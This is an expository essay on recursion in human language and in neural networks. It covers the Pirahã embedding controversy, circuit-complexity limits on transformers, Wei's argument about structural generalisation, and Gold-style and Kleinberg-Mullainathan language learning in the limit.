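Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002), in *The Faculty of Language*, distinguished a broad language faculty, which includes hearing, speech and thought, from a narrow one that belongs to language alone. They suggested that the narrow faculty contains only recursion and that no other species has it. Pinker and Jackendoff (2005) disagreed, arguing that language has many other specialised parts and that recursion also occurs outside it.

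About 800 hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian rainforest speak Pirahã, and hardly any of them speak another language. The American linguist Daniel Everett, who had published a grammar of Pirahã in 1986, reported that it has no embedding, numbers or colour terms (Everett 2005). He attributed all three gaps to a cultural rule that people talk only about matters within their immediate experience.

In *Pirahã Exceptionality*, Nevins, Pesetsky and Rodrigues (2009) reanalysed the language using mainly Everett's own earlier descriptions, which had included embedded clauses. Levinson illustrates the disagreement with an example that translates word for word as "he see-well he arrow make", with a suffix, *-sai*, on the last verb. Everett reads it as two sentences, "He is really smart. He makes arrows", and takes *-sai* to mean that the information is already familiar. Nevins and colleagues read it as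 one sentence, "He is really good at making arrows", in which *-sai* marks the embedded clause.

Nevins and colleagues also argued that some of the gaps are real but unremarkable. Pirahã seems to allow only one possessor before a noun, so "John's brother's house" has no direct equivalent. Kotowski and Härtl (2011), in *Recursion and the Language Faculty*, point out that German does not allow stacked possessors before a noun either, and nobody attributes the German restriction to a cultural preference for immediate experience.

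### Seventeen stories

Futrell, Stearns and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus Investigation of Syntactic Embedding in Pirahã*, looked for embedding in 17 stories containing 1,149 sentences and 6,830 words. Steve Sheldon collected thirteen of the stories in the 1970s, and Everett, a co-author of the study, collected the other four.

Their test was whether one clause depends on another. "John went to jail because he drove drunk" is one sentence, since "because he drove drunk" cannot stand alone, while "John drove drunk. That's why he went to jail" is two, because each part can. So they looked for words or endings that appear only when there is a second clause to attach to. The suffix *-sai* failed the test, since many of its 262 occurrences have no plausible embedded clause nearby. Another ending, *-aó*, might mean "when" in 24 of its 34 occurrences as a verb ending, but the other ten had no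 suitable clause.

They found no unambiguous embedding of one sentence or noun phrase in another. To help interpret this, they reported how often some of the same constructions occur in a corpus of English telephone calls. Multiplying those rates by 1,149 gives the number to expect if Pirahã storytellers used the constructions as often as English speakers do on the phone.

| Construction | Expected at English rates | Found in Pirahã |
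|---|---|---|
| Nouns joined by "or" | 13 | 0 |
| Nouns joined by "and" | 31 | 5 at most, all doubtful |
| A possessor inside a possessor | 2 | 1 at most, doubtful |
| A quotation with parts of the main clause on both sides | 0.15 | 0 |

The absence of "or" is informative, although storytellers may have less use for alternatives than people talking on the phone. The absence of nested possessors is uninformative because a corpus of this size could easily contain none even if the language allowed them. The only construction in the table that involves centre-embedding is so rare in English that the corpus would need several thousand more sentences for even one example to be expected.

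Two choices also made embedding harder to find. First, Everett decided where each sentence ended. The original transcriptions had 745 sentences, and his later analysis divided the same stories into 1,149. If a sentence break separates two clauses, neither can be embedded in the other. The corpus includes both sets of boundaries, so other linguists can check what difference they make. Second, Futrell and colleagues left out quotations, reasonably, because people can quote anything, including an owl's hoot. But the most common verb for speaking is followed by reported speech in 183 of its 191 uses, and they accept that one could treat the speech as part of the sentence.

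Futrell and colleagues were cautious in their conclusions because the stories fit both a finite and an infinite language. They wrote a pattern without recursion that matches every sentence in the corpus. The pattern allows up to three subjects, three objects and so on, in a fixed order. Changing "up to three" to "any number" makes the language infinite, and the pattern still fits all the stories.

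### Does Pirahã refute the hypothesis?

Hauser and colleagues answered Everett before the corpus study, in a 2005 paper that Levinson quotes. They argued that even if he is right about Pirahã, a language without obvious recursion is no evidence that its speakers could not learn one that has it. Similarly, they wrote, some languages have only three vowels, and this does not cast doubt on people's ability to master five or ten. Legate and colleagues also read the hypothesis as a claim about a human capacity, which each language may use to any extent.

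Nevins and colleagues added that embedded clauses are only one example of recursion. In Chomsky's recent theory, an operation called Merge joins two items into a unit, which can then join with something else. "Bill played accordion" requires Merge to apply to its own output. A language without recursion in this sense could not have sentences of more than two words, but Pirahã has longer sentences.

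Everett (2009), in *Pirahã culture and grammar*, argued that Pirahã falsifies the hypothesis's only prediction, that recursion is the essential property of human language. In a final reply to his critics, Everett (2013) objected that if one takes Chomsky's defence seriously, the work is no longer empirical. Gibson (2024), in *Composition, not infinity*, agrees with Everett about what the 2002 paper meant, arguing that it equates recursion with putting a phrase inside another of the same type. Futrell and colleagues note that the 2002 paper's only example is putting "Mary thinks that" in front of a sentence.

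Everett has a good case against the appeal to Merge, since any language with three-word sentences would confirm the hypothesis. The appeal to capacity, however, can be tested. It predicts that a Pirahã child who grew up among Portuguese speakers would learn Portuguese relative clauses as easily as any other child, though such cases are hard to find because few Pirahã learn another language. Levinson complains that this defence is hard to reconcile with calling recursion the one crucial feature of language. It is odd for the essential part of a faculty to be optional, but not contradictory.

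Chomsky held that everyone who knows a language has mastered rules that can extend it without limit. If Pirahã sentences have a maximum length, a person can know a human language completely without meeting that standard, even if they could have learned a language that meets it. Pullum (2024), in *Daniel Everett on Pirahã syntax*, thinks the dispute has little general importance, partly because linguists have described many other languages in much the same terms. Legate and colleagues contest several of those descriptions. They find embedded clauses in every language other than Pirahã that Levinson cites as lacking evidence of unlimited embedding.

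### What a finite record can settle

Recorded sentences can refute a proposed limit on nesting. In 1969 the linguist Peter Reich proposed a finite-state grammar of English that allows only one layer of centre-embedding. In 1982 Anne De Roeck and her colleagues published examples of two layers from real texts, and Karlsson's historical cases have three. A deeper example could refute a limit of three in the same way, but failing to find one would not prove the limit, because any finite collection of sentences fits some finite language.

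Counting also cannot show where a limit on nesting comes from, since Miller and Chomsky's M, which runs out of memory, and M\*, whose rules limit nesting, would produce the same counts. According to Trotzke and colleagues, Karlsson puts the limits in the grammar even though he traces them to short-term memory. They prefer to leave the limits out of the grammar because ordinary processing difficulties already account for the German figures.

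Linguists can use a record of language use to help choose between grammars if they also consider simplicity. Legate and colleagues describe two studies by Perfors and colleagues, who compared grammars of what adults say to children. In one, a grammar with phrases did better than a finite-state grammar, although the utterances averaged 2.6 words and none had centre-embedding. In the other, the best grammar combined recursive rules with rules of limited depth. This result fits Kornai's suggestion that linguists should decide rule by rule, but it still depends on preferring the simplest description. Futrell and colleagues considered such a comparison for Pirahã and judged the available methods inadequate.

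To find a limit in the grammar, linguists need to ask speakers about sentences too short and simple to strain memory. The German possessors are one case, since three words are enough to produce the problem. Kayardild, an Australian language, may be another. In the usual analysis, every word in an embedded clause takes a special ending that nothing can follow. A speaker can say "This is the turtle uncle speared from the raft" but cannot add a relative clause about the raft, because its words would need a second such ending. A later analysis removes this restriction.

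Asking speakers directly can also reveal structures that they seldom use. Speakers of Amele, a language of Papua New Guinea, accepted a sentence with two layers of centre-embedding as grammatical but clumsy. It meant "Naus told me that Duwe had said she had already planted her new garden". In recorded Amele texts, speakers usually leave out the verb "say" in such sentences. For Pirahã, Legate and colleagues knew of no published attempt to elicit more than one layer.

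Fieldworkers could also test whether two clauses form one sentence by using a verb like "disbelieve" in the first. In Warlpiri, another Australian language, speakers can say "They don't believe that man that he is going hunting" without claiming that he is going hunting. They do claim it if they say "They don't believe that man. He is going hunting." If Pirahã speakers understood a pair of clauses like the first Warlpiri example, juxtaposition would be a poor explanation of the pair, even without a word for "that".

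Comparing English sentences whose relative clauses are nested to the same depth but differ in difficulty helps distinguish a limit in the grammar from a limit in memory. A memory limit should shift with the length of the clauses and how obvious their meaning is, while a grammatical limit should stay at the same depth.

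## What neural networks can represent and learn of unbounded nesting

Neural networks are easier to examine than speakers. Programmers choose how many layers a network has and how precisely it stores numbers, and mathematicians can prove what such a network can compute. Programmers can also train small networks on artificial languages and test them on deeper nesting than in the training examples.

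### Every real network is a finite automaton

A language model computes its next token only from the tokens in its context window. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a small window of 1,000 has 50,000^1,000 possible full windows, or about 10^4,699, and we can treat each as a state. When the model adds a token, the oldest one drops out and the window moves to another state. The model is therefore a finite automaton, and no finite automaton can handle self-embedding of unlimited depth. The same is true of older networks that read one word at a time and keep a running memory of fixed size.

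The proof is sound, but it settles nothing about Chomsky's criterion, because it applies equally to brains. A brain has finitely many cells, and noise prevents any of them from storing unlimited information. The proof also applies to a pocket calculator, yet nobody concludes that a calculator lacks the rules of addition because its display fits only ten digits. Miller and Chomsky argued that people know rules they lack the working memory to apply, and defenders of machines can make the same argument.

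Theorists therefore let the input grow without limit, let some of the network's resources grow with it, hold the others fixed, and work out what the network can do. Much of the disagreement about transformers concerns which resources should grow.

### Counting states in a bracket language

Linguists and computer scientists often study nesting with Dyck languages, which consist of correctly matched brackets, without the complication of words. With two types of bracket, "([])" is matched and "([)]" is not. How many states does a recogniser need if there are k types of bracket and no string nests more than m deep?

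A recognizer of nested brackets must track which brackets are still open, and in what order. After "([" it must accept "])" and reject ")]", and after "[(" it must do the opposite, so the two openings must leave it in different states. Any two different stacks of open brackets must also leave it in different states. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of three, there are 15 possible stacks: one empty, two with one bracket, four with two and eight with three. In general, k types and a maximum depth of m give 1 + k + k² + … + k^m stacks, or (k^(m+1) − 1)/(k − 1) when k > 1. One more state can cover all strings that can no longer be completed correctly.

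Although there are many of these states, storing the current one takes only about m log₂ k bits, plus a little to record how many brackets are open. At most m brackets are open at once, and identifying each one takes log₂ k bits.

| Bracket types (k) | Greatest depth (m) | Possible stacks | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 15 | 4 |
| 2 | 20 | 2,097,151 | 21 |
| 100 | 3 | 1,010,101 | 20 |
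| 50,000 | 3 | about 1.25 × 10^14 | 47 |

Chomsky objected in 1956 that a finite automaton with a depth limit would be too complex to be a useful grammar. This is a good objection to an automaton written as a table with a row for each state, but it is much weaker against a device that builds its states out of parts. For example, the device might have three slots and two rules: put each opening bracket in the next free slot, and clear the last filled slot when the matching closing bracket arrives. Adding a fourth slot would raise the limit without changing the rules, which is how Miller and Chomsky's device M should behave. A network with a few dozen on-off units has enough memory for this, but that doesn't show whether training would organise the units in that way.

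### Matching brackets without a stack

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that process every token in the window in parallel. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds to a token's list a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, giving the most relevant ones the most weight. The layer then performs a small calculation on each list. The number of layers does not depend on the length of the input, and a transformer has no stack.

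Brackets of a single type don't need one. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a short program that recognises them up to a depth of four. They write it in C-RASP, a programming language whose programs translate directly into transformers. In words, it runs as follows:

- At every position, count the opening and closing brackets so far.
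- Check that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones.
- Check that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones by more than four.
- At the end, check that the two counts are equal.

If we delete the third instruction, the program recognises matched brackets of any depth. The version with the limit is longer, as in Kornai's calculation about "great-". The unlimited version needs larger numbers for longer strings. A string of a million brackets may need a count of half a million, which takes 19 bits. Since the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the length, theorists call a network with this much precision a log-precision transformer.

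Log precision is also enough for several types of bracket. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers*, note that a transformer with this precision can store positions, count symbols and check whether the numbers at two positions are equal. It can use these operations to count the open brackets at each point. Each closing bracket then attends to the latest opening bracket at its own level, and the network checks that the two match in type. In "([])", the "]" closes level two, where the latest opening bracket is "[", and the ")" closes level one, where it is "(". The procedure takes the same few layers at any depth.

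Weaker transformers are enough when nesting has a fixed maximum depth. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a proof that transformers in which each token attends to exactly one earlier token recognise exactly the star-free languages. These are finite-state languages that depend on the order of symbols but not on periodic counting, such as checking whether a count is odd or even. They include matched brackets up to any fixed depth, but not matched brackets of unlimited depth, which no finite automaton can recognise.

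### A ceiling on transformers that answer at once

Understanding a nested sentence can require evaluating its parts from the inside out, as well as matching paired words such as "either" and "or". In "either both true and it is not the case that false or false", the part "it is not the case that false" is true, which makes the "both ... and" part true, which makes the whole sentence true. Each step needs the result of the step inside it, whereas a transformer can match all the brackets in a string simultaneously.

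Computer scientists measure this difference with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates that signals pass through once, from input to output. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path, which corresponds to the time it takes if all gates can work at once. A problem is in the class TC0 if circuits of one fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, using gates that add up any number of weighted inputs and switch on if the total exceeds a threshold. A problem is in NC1 if circuits can solve it using gates with at most two inputs and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input adds only a fixed number of steps. In both classes, the number of gates may grow only as a power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

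Matching brackets is in TC0, and every TC0 problem is also in NC1. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating nested formulas with "and", "or" and "not" is NC1-complete, meaning that every problem in NC1 reduces to it by a very simple translation. So if any problem in NC1 lies outside TC0, formula evaluation does.

A transformer that answers without writing anything first has a fixed number of layers, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can do the sums and divisions in each layer. William Merrill, Ashish Sabharwal and others used this to prove that such a transformer can solve only problems in TC0. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, no fixed number of layers can evaluate formulas of every depth. TC0 is only an upper bound because, as Altabaa and colleagues point out, transformers with fixed precision cannot solve some of the problems in it.

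### Repeating layers to parse a sentence

A transformer can exceed this limit if it repeats some of its layers more times for longer inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that about log N repetitions for an input of N tokens are enough for all finite-state languages. Whether they were also enough for context-free languages remained open until Jerad and colleagues proved that they are. The grammars of these languages, like Chomsky's, have rules that rewrite one symbol at a time regardless of its neighbours.

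Their transformer has to determine, for each stretch of the sentence and each type of phrase, whether the stretch can be a phrase of that type. It tries every way of cutting the tree in two, and checks the phrase below the cut separately from the rest of the tree, which has a gap where that phrase was. Well-chosen cuts leave pieces of roughly equal size, so about log N rounds of cutting are enough for a sentence of N words. Combining neighbouring phrases one layer of the tree at a time would be slower, because the tree of a right-branching sentence is about as deep as the sentence is long.

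Trying all the cuts at once takes space, which Jerad and colleagues provide by adding blank tokens after the sentence. The step that needs the most space involves six positions: the two ends of a phrase, the two ends of its gap and the two ends of an intermediate phrase between them. A sentence of N tokens therefore needs about N^6 blanks. Grammars with special properties need fewer. The figures for 20 tokens ignore constant factors.

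| Type of grammar | Blank tokens | For 20 tokens | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | N^6 | 64,000,000 | log N |
| Unambiguous: no string has two structures | N³ | 8,000 | (log N)² |
| Unambiguous and linear | N² | 400 | log N |

A grammar is linear if each rule leaves at most one symbol to rewrite, as in the rule Z → aZa from Chomsky's mirror-image language. English is ambiguous, as in "pancakes or bacon and eggs", so a faithful grammar of English would fall in the row that requires the most resources. The theorem covers only yes-or-no recognition (weak generation), even though the transformer evaluates possible phrase structures in the process.

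Jerad and colleagues trained both kinds of transformer on artificial languages, and the looped and padded ones often did better than those with a fixed number of layers. The largest gains, between four and eight percentage points of accuracy, were on three of the harder languages: brackets of two types nested without limit, palindromes, and true formulas. Only the formulas require computation beyond TC0, because a few layers can in principle match brackets and check palindromes. The gains on brackets and palindromes must therefore have another cause, perhaps that the extra layers make a solution easier to find in training.

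### What training finds

A theorem about what a transformer can compute guarantees only that some setting of its weights would work. Training has to find such a setting from a finite number of examples, and it can fail even on very simple problems. Parity, the question of whether a string contains an even number of 1s, is in TC0, so the upper bound on what transformers can compute does not rule it out. Yet Altabaa and colleagues found that transformers answering immediately failed to fit even their training examples. Michael Hahn, a computational linguist at Saarland University, and Mark Rofin had earlier traced such failures to sensitivity. Changing any single symbol in the string changes the answer, and training tends to settle on functions that are less sensitive to such changes.

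Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do against the behaviour of small transformers and large language models. No theory fitted all the results. Predictions that a problem would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy, because predictions of ease usually depend on a network that somebody designed by hand, which training may never produce.

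Some predictions that a task would be hard for transformers also failed. Trained transformers learned to judge whether a string contains more a's than b's, even for strings longer than any in training, although theories in which a token can attend to only one other token imply that they can't. This is encouraging for nesting, because recognising brackets of one type at any depth also depends on comparing two counts. But how well transformers handled longer strings varied greatly with how they encoded each token's position, and no single encoding was best for every problem.

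Yang and colleagues studied how long the examples must be for an ideal learner to be sure of a rule. The learner sees every string up to some length L, correctly labelled, and knows that the rule is a C-RASP program of at most a given size. Earlier work had given formulas for a sufficient L for one-layer programs and some two-layer programs. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute a sufficient L for two-layer programs in general, or for deeper ones.

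The proof turns equations into languages. For the equation x × y = z, it constructs a program that accepts only strings in which the number of x's times the number of y's equals the number of z's. Combining such programs can turn any system of these equations into a program that accepts some string if and only if the equations have a solution in whole numbers. If we could compute L, we could run the program on every string up to that length, and if it accepted none, we would know that the equations have no solution. But Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, so L cannot be computed.

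If a transformer's numbers all have fixed precision, as they do on real computers, a sufficient string length L can be computed. It is exponential in the size of the program, and in the worst case a learner needs strings that long. Simple rules may need much shorter ones. To learn which of two letters is more frequent, a one-layer learner needs only strings no longer than about the square of the largest constant in the program. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for transformers but does not show that they will fail on any particular language. A learner might also keep producing correct sentences forever without having settled on the right rule.

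Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models with between 50 million and 3 billion weights learned to add 15-digit numbers but failed on 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30 digits could handle 60, and past a certain point extra examples made little difference. So a failure just beyond the training range doesn't show that a network could never have learned the rule.

### Writing before answering

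Most current language models can write a chain of thought, intermediate text that they can reread before answering. This lets a transformer take more steps on harder problems. Theorists have proved that, with suitable weights and enough room to write, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. Such a transformer could parse sentences and evaluate formulas of any depth. Several researchers explained the success of chain of thought by arguing that it lets transformers compute functions outside TC0.

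Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, showed that this explanation doesn't carry over to learning. They used an idealised learner that considers only transformers that reproduce all the training examples up to some length, and favours simple ones whose operations depend on the distance between tokens, not on their positions in the text. Earlier theorists had proved that this learner eventually extends any procedure that C-RASP can express to longer inputs. Kraus and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program with a fixed vocabulary can answer a yes-or-no question by writing a chain of thought, the question was already in TC0. On this account, writing a chain of thought does not give a transformer any power beyond TC0 that it can reliably extend to longer problems.

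The two main obstacles are that transformers have trouble copying long strings that contain repetitions, and trouble finding the latest of several entries about the same thing. Kraus and colleagues overcome both by changing the format of the text. They give each place in the model's notes its own label, called a signpost. They also have the model record changes instead of values, so that it writes "place 7: from 0 to 1" instead of "place 7 is 1". To find the current value of place 7, the model can compare the number of changes to 1 with the number of changes away from 1, without having to find the latest entry. With an unlimited supply of labels, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and its notes grow only in proportion to the number of steps the machine takes.

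To test this, Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with six layers and 25 million weights on problems up to 30 symbols long, then gave them problems up to 60. For parity, the new format requires only counting. Given 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", one more word than there are 1s, and the last word is its answer. Models trained this way were still accurate at double the training length, while those trained on an ordinary step-by-step format failed. On a problem that requires tracking the order of five objects as they change places, labels extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and also recording changes extended it further. Labels also markedly improved the evaluation of true-or-false formulas, the NC1-complete problem. These figures slightly overstate the method's performance because they come from the best three of seven runs.

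### Wei's argument that transformers cannot learn structure

Wei (2026) uses these results in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* to argue that transformers can't learn to interpret sentences of unlimited depth. Researchers had tested such abilities without defining them. In Wei's definition, a language has a finite set of operations and a finite set of values, such as "and", "or" and "not" with the values true and false. We build expressions by applying operations to values or to other expressions. A system has structural generalisation if it gives the right value for every expression, however deep.

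The requirement that a model handle nesting of every depth is an assumption. Wei defends it using two benchmarks, COGS (2020) and SLOG (2023), in which a model must translate English sentences into logical formulas. According to Wei, the COGS training sentences have at most two levels of embedding and the test sentences have three to twelve. SLOG's tests also go to twelve. Few people use sentences that deep, but SLOG's designers say that they mean to test linguistic competence, not to imitate human limits. Wei asks why anyone who accepts this aim should stop at twelve levels and not thirteen.

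A program with the rules written into it would meet the definition, so Wei concentrates on whether a system can acquire the ability from examples. The argument runs as follows:

1. English has "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that", which speakers can nest. Interpreting English is therefore at least as hard as evaluating formulas, and so NC1-hard.
2. If TC0 is smaller than NC1, interpreting English is outside TC0.
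3. By the theorem of Kraus and colleagues, a transformer with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings cannot learn a procedure outside TC0 that works at every length, even with a chain of thought.
4. So such a transformer can't learn to interpret English at every depth.

On this view, a transformer that does well has learned what Wei calls a mirage, a function that matches the real rule as far as anyone has tested but differs from it beyond that. For example, Wei cites a report that Google's T5 transformer learned to handle chains of prepositional phrases only up to the depth of the examples researchers had added to its training data.

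### Does the argument hold?

Step 2 depends on a separation of constant-depth from logarithmic-depth circuits, which *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes as widely believed but unproven. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), a proof seemed far off in June, when nobody had strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. In October, Altabaa and colleagues still listed the separation as a conjecture. The following month Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a famous statement about the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1. Wei's conclusion is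 therefore conditional, though most specialists accept the assumption.

The theorem behind step 3 is also weaker than Wei's version of it. Kraus and colleagues proved that, for a problem outside TC0, generalization from training length n to test length f(n) will fail infinitely often for some function f. Wei leaves out "for some function f". Because f may grow extremely fast, the theorem is compatible with a learner that always handles strings a thousand times longer than its examples and fails only far beyond that, perhaps at depths no speaker or benchmark would ever reach.

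The idealised learner is another weak point, because its success depends on what C-RASP can express. Kraus and colleagues describe C-RASP as highly predictive of real training, but later tests by Altabaa and colleagues found an exception. C-RASP can't efficiently represent attention that depends on what the tokens contain, which implies that transformers should do badly at following a chain of look-ups through a text. But small transformers learned this task and extended it to longer inputs, so C-RASP is not an exact account of what transformers can learn. The task may well be in TC0, so the result doesn't show that they can learn anything outside that class.

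The fixed vocabulary is the most important condition for the ceiling, which disappears with an unlimited supply of labels. Wei rejects this solution because Humboldt's formula requires finite means. Spelling the labels out in digits would not help, because the theorem also covers a fixed vocabulary of ten digits. However, Kraus and colleagues point out that any real transformer has a fixed window, and that half as many labels as the window has positions are enough to mark everything in it. Only the idealised transformer, whose window grows forever, runs out of labels. The idealisation is lopsided because it gives the transformer unlimited room to write but no new way to refer to places in what it has written. By contrast, Miller and Chomsky's imagined speaker, who had pencil and paper, could point to any place on the sheet.

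The theorem doesn't apply to systems with certain other resources. The looped transformers of Jerad and colleagues repeat their layers without writing anything, so a fixed vocabulary doesn't restrict what passes from one repetition to the next. Jerad and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but Wei regards it as an open question whether training can find them in networks of this type. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network with an external stack, or to one that writes a program and has a computer run it. The computer provides loops and storage, but it has only the meanings of "both" and "either" that the model gives it.

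### What COGS and SLOG measure

Wei reports that transformers scored 40.6 per cent on SLOG, while AM-Parser, a system with built-in rules, scored 70.8 per cent. AM-Parser uses a neural network to label each word with the operation that combines it with others, and a hand-written program then carries out those operations. Wei considers the comparison unfair because AM-Parser is given the rules for combining meanings, while the transformers have to learn them. Wei argues that this explains the gap, because those rules are the NC1-hard half of the task.

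The objection about fairness is right, but the explanation is doubtful, because the benchmarks test translation into a formula rather than evaluation, and translating can be much easier. To translate "either both true and it is not the case that false or false", we can write OR for "either", AND for "both" and NOT for "it is not the case that", copy the truth values, and leave out "and" and "or". The result, "OR AND true NOT false false", is a complete formula with only one reading, and we can write it word by word without keeping track of the nesting. Evaluating such formulas may be outside TC0. Wei's definition also assumes a finite set of values, whereas the formulas in COGS and SLOG get longer as the sentences do.

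Real sentences are harder to translate than this, because the translator has to work out who did what to whom. But when a transformer fails at depth four on a chain like "the cat on the mat in the house", the NC1 limit is not the reason, since the chain has no nested results to evaluate. T5's failure to go beyond its training depth is good evidence about what that model learned, and should be explained by its training rather than by circuit theory. Wei concedes that nobody has yet established which categories of test sentence are NC1-hard and which are in TC0.

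Wei notes that the benchmarks are also limited because their sentences come from artificial grammars with rules fixed in advance. One test requires models to move a prepositional phrase from the object of a sentence to its subject. How natural the result sounds depends on the verb, so a model that has learned real English may have reason not to produce it. The pattern also suits English better than Japanese or Turkish, where modifiers come before the noun. The SLOG scores date from 2023, so they describe the models of that time.

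Wei is right that no finite benchmark can distinguish a transformer that has learned the rule from one that only imitates it well. Tests on people have the same limitation, so in both cases the evidence has to come from the pattern of failures. If a transformer has learned the rule, its accuracy should fall gradually with depth, recover when it has more room to write notes, and not drop sharply at the greatest depth in its training data. Whether small transformers trained from scratch meet that standard depends on the problem, the position encoding and the format of their notes. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers with a similar architecture, so a model's training matters as well as its design.

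## Producing endless new sentences without identifying the grammar

The limits on what a transformer can learn depend partly on how transformers work. An older line of theory, which E. Mark Gold began in 1967, concerns what any learner could infer from examples, regardless of its design or computing power. According to *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007), Gold wanted "a precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'".

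### Naming the language

Gold's model is a game between a learner and an adversary. The adversary secretly picks a language from a list that the learner knows, then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language was picked. The learner wins if from some point on its guess is always right, although nobody tells it when it has reached that point. Gold called this identification in the limit.

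For many lists, no learner can win on every language. Suppose the list contains the infinite language of Ann and Bob ("Ann sleeps", "Bob thinks that Ann sleeps" and so on) and all its finite subsets. A learner that always names the set of sentences seen so far will win on every finite language, but on the infinite one its guess will never stop growing. If a learner instead names the infinite language from the start, it will win only on that one.

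Johnson (2004) describes in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* how the adversary can defeat any cleverer learner too. The finite subsets include the languages that cap "thinks that" at a particular depth. The adversary repeats the two sentences of depth 0 until the learner names the language capped at 0. It then adds the four sentences of depth 1 and repeats them all until the learner names the language capped at 1, and so on. If the learner never names the next capped language, the adversary repeats the same sentences forever, and the learner loses on that language. If the learner always names it, its guess changes endlessly while the adversary reveals every sentence of the infinite language, so the learner loses on the infinite language.

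In 1980 the computer scientist Dana Angluin worked out which lists of languages a learner can handle. Each language on the list needs a telltale, a finite set of its strings that is not contained in any smaller language on the list that lies entirely inside it. The learner also needs a procedure for listing the telltales. The infinite language of Ann and Bob has no telltale, because any finite set of its sentences is itself a language on the list.

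Many cognitive scientists have treated Gold's theorem as an argument that children need innate knowledge of language. Johnson corrects misreadings on both sides of that debate. The theorem applies to lists of languages rather than single ones, since a learner that always names English will identify English, however complicated it is. It also covers learners with biases and preferences, so no strategy can identify every language on a list that contains all the finite languages and one infinite language. The list has to be smaller. If it leaves out all the finite languages, only the infinite one remains, and the learner can name it at once. McCoy and colleagues taught people a small artificial language, and the people extended its nesting beyond the depth of their examples, as if they had ruled out a cap on depth or thought one unlikely. But if the language did have a cap, a learner of this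 kind could never discover it from examples, because every sentence it heard would also fit the unlimited language.

### Producing sentences instead

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's adversary but changes the learner's task. After each revealed string, the learner has to produce a string of its own. It wins if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the adversary's language and is one the adversary has not yet revealed. Every language on the list must be infinite, since otherwise the learner would run out of new strings. The learner can check whether a string belongs to any particular language on the list but doesn't know which language the adversary picked.

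They proved that one algorithm wins this game on every list, even an infinite one, as long as its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One such list contains all the context-free languages, and identification is impossible for that list.

Number sequences show how a learner can produce new sentences without identifying the language. Numbers can stand in for sentences because the theorem does not depend on what the strings are like. Let each language be a sequence of whole numbers with equal steps, which either has a first number and goes up forever or runs endlessly in both directions. A learner that has seen 7 and 19 can produce 31, 43, 55 and so on, skipping any that the adversary has revealed, because every sequence that contains 7 and 19 also contains these. It does not need to know whether the step is 12, 4 or 1. It also cannot tell whether the sequence starts somewhere below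 the lowest number it has seen or has no start at all, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that no learner can identify every language on this list.

### The algorithm on a short list

On other lists, the languages that fit the examples may have no further strings in common, so the learner has to risk a wrong answer. An obvious method is to go down the list and stay with the first language that fits. Suppose the list is the multiples of 2, of 3, of 4 and of 8, in that order, and the adversary has picked the multiples of 4. The learner would stay with the multiples of 2 forever, since every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2, and it might keep producing wrong answers such as 6 and 10.

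Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this problem by having the learner prefer smaller languages. At step t, the learner considers only the first t languages on the list.

1. It crosses out each language that lacks a number the adversary has revealed.
2. It marks a remaining language as critical if every remaining language before it on the list contains it.
3. It takes the last critical language and produces the smallest number in it that the adversary has not revealed.

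Suppose that the adversary reveals 24, 48, 72, 8 and 4.

| Step | Number revealed | Languages still possible (multiples of) | Critical languages | Learner's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 (wrong) |
| 2 | 48 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2 (wrong) |
| 3 | 72 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 (wrong) |
| 4 | 8 | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4, 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 12 |

At step 3 the multiples of 4 fit everything the learner has seen, but they are not critical, because the multiples of 3 also fit and do not contain them. The 8 rules out the multiples of 3. At step 4 the learner works from the wrong language, the multiples of 8, but still produces a right answer. At step 5 the adversary's language could just as well be the multiples of 2, and 12 would still be right.

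The same reasoning works for any list of languages. Only finitely many come before the right one. The adversary must eventually reveal a string missing from each earlier language that doesn't contain the whole of the right language, which rules that language out. The remaining earlier languages all contain the right language, so it is critical from then on. Each critical language contains all the critical languages after it, so the last one is either the right language or a part of it. The learner can then safely produce any string in the last critical language, although it never knows that it has reached this point.

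A computer cannot in general check whether one infinite language contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore give a second version of the algorithm, which compares only the first m strings of each language and increases m as it searches for a string to output.

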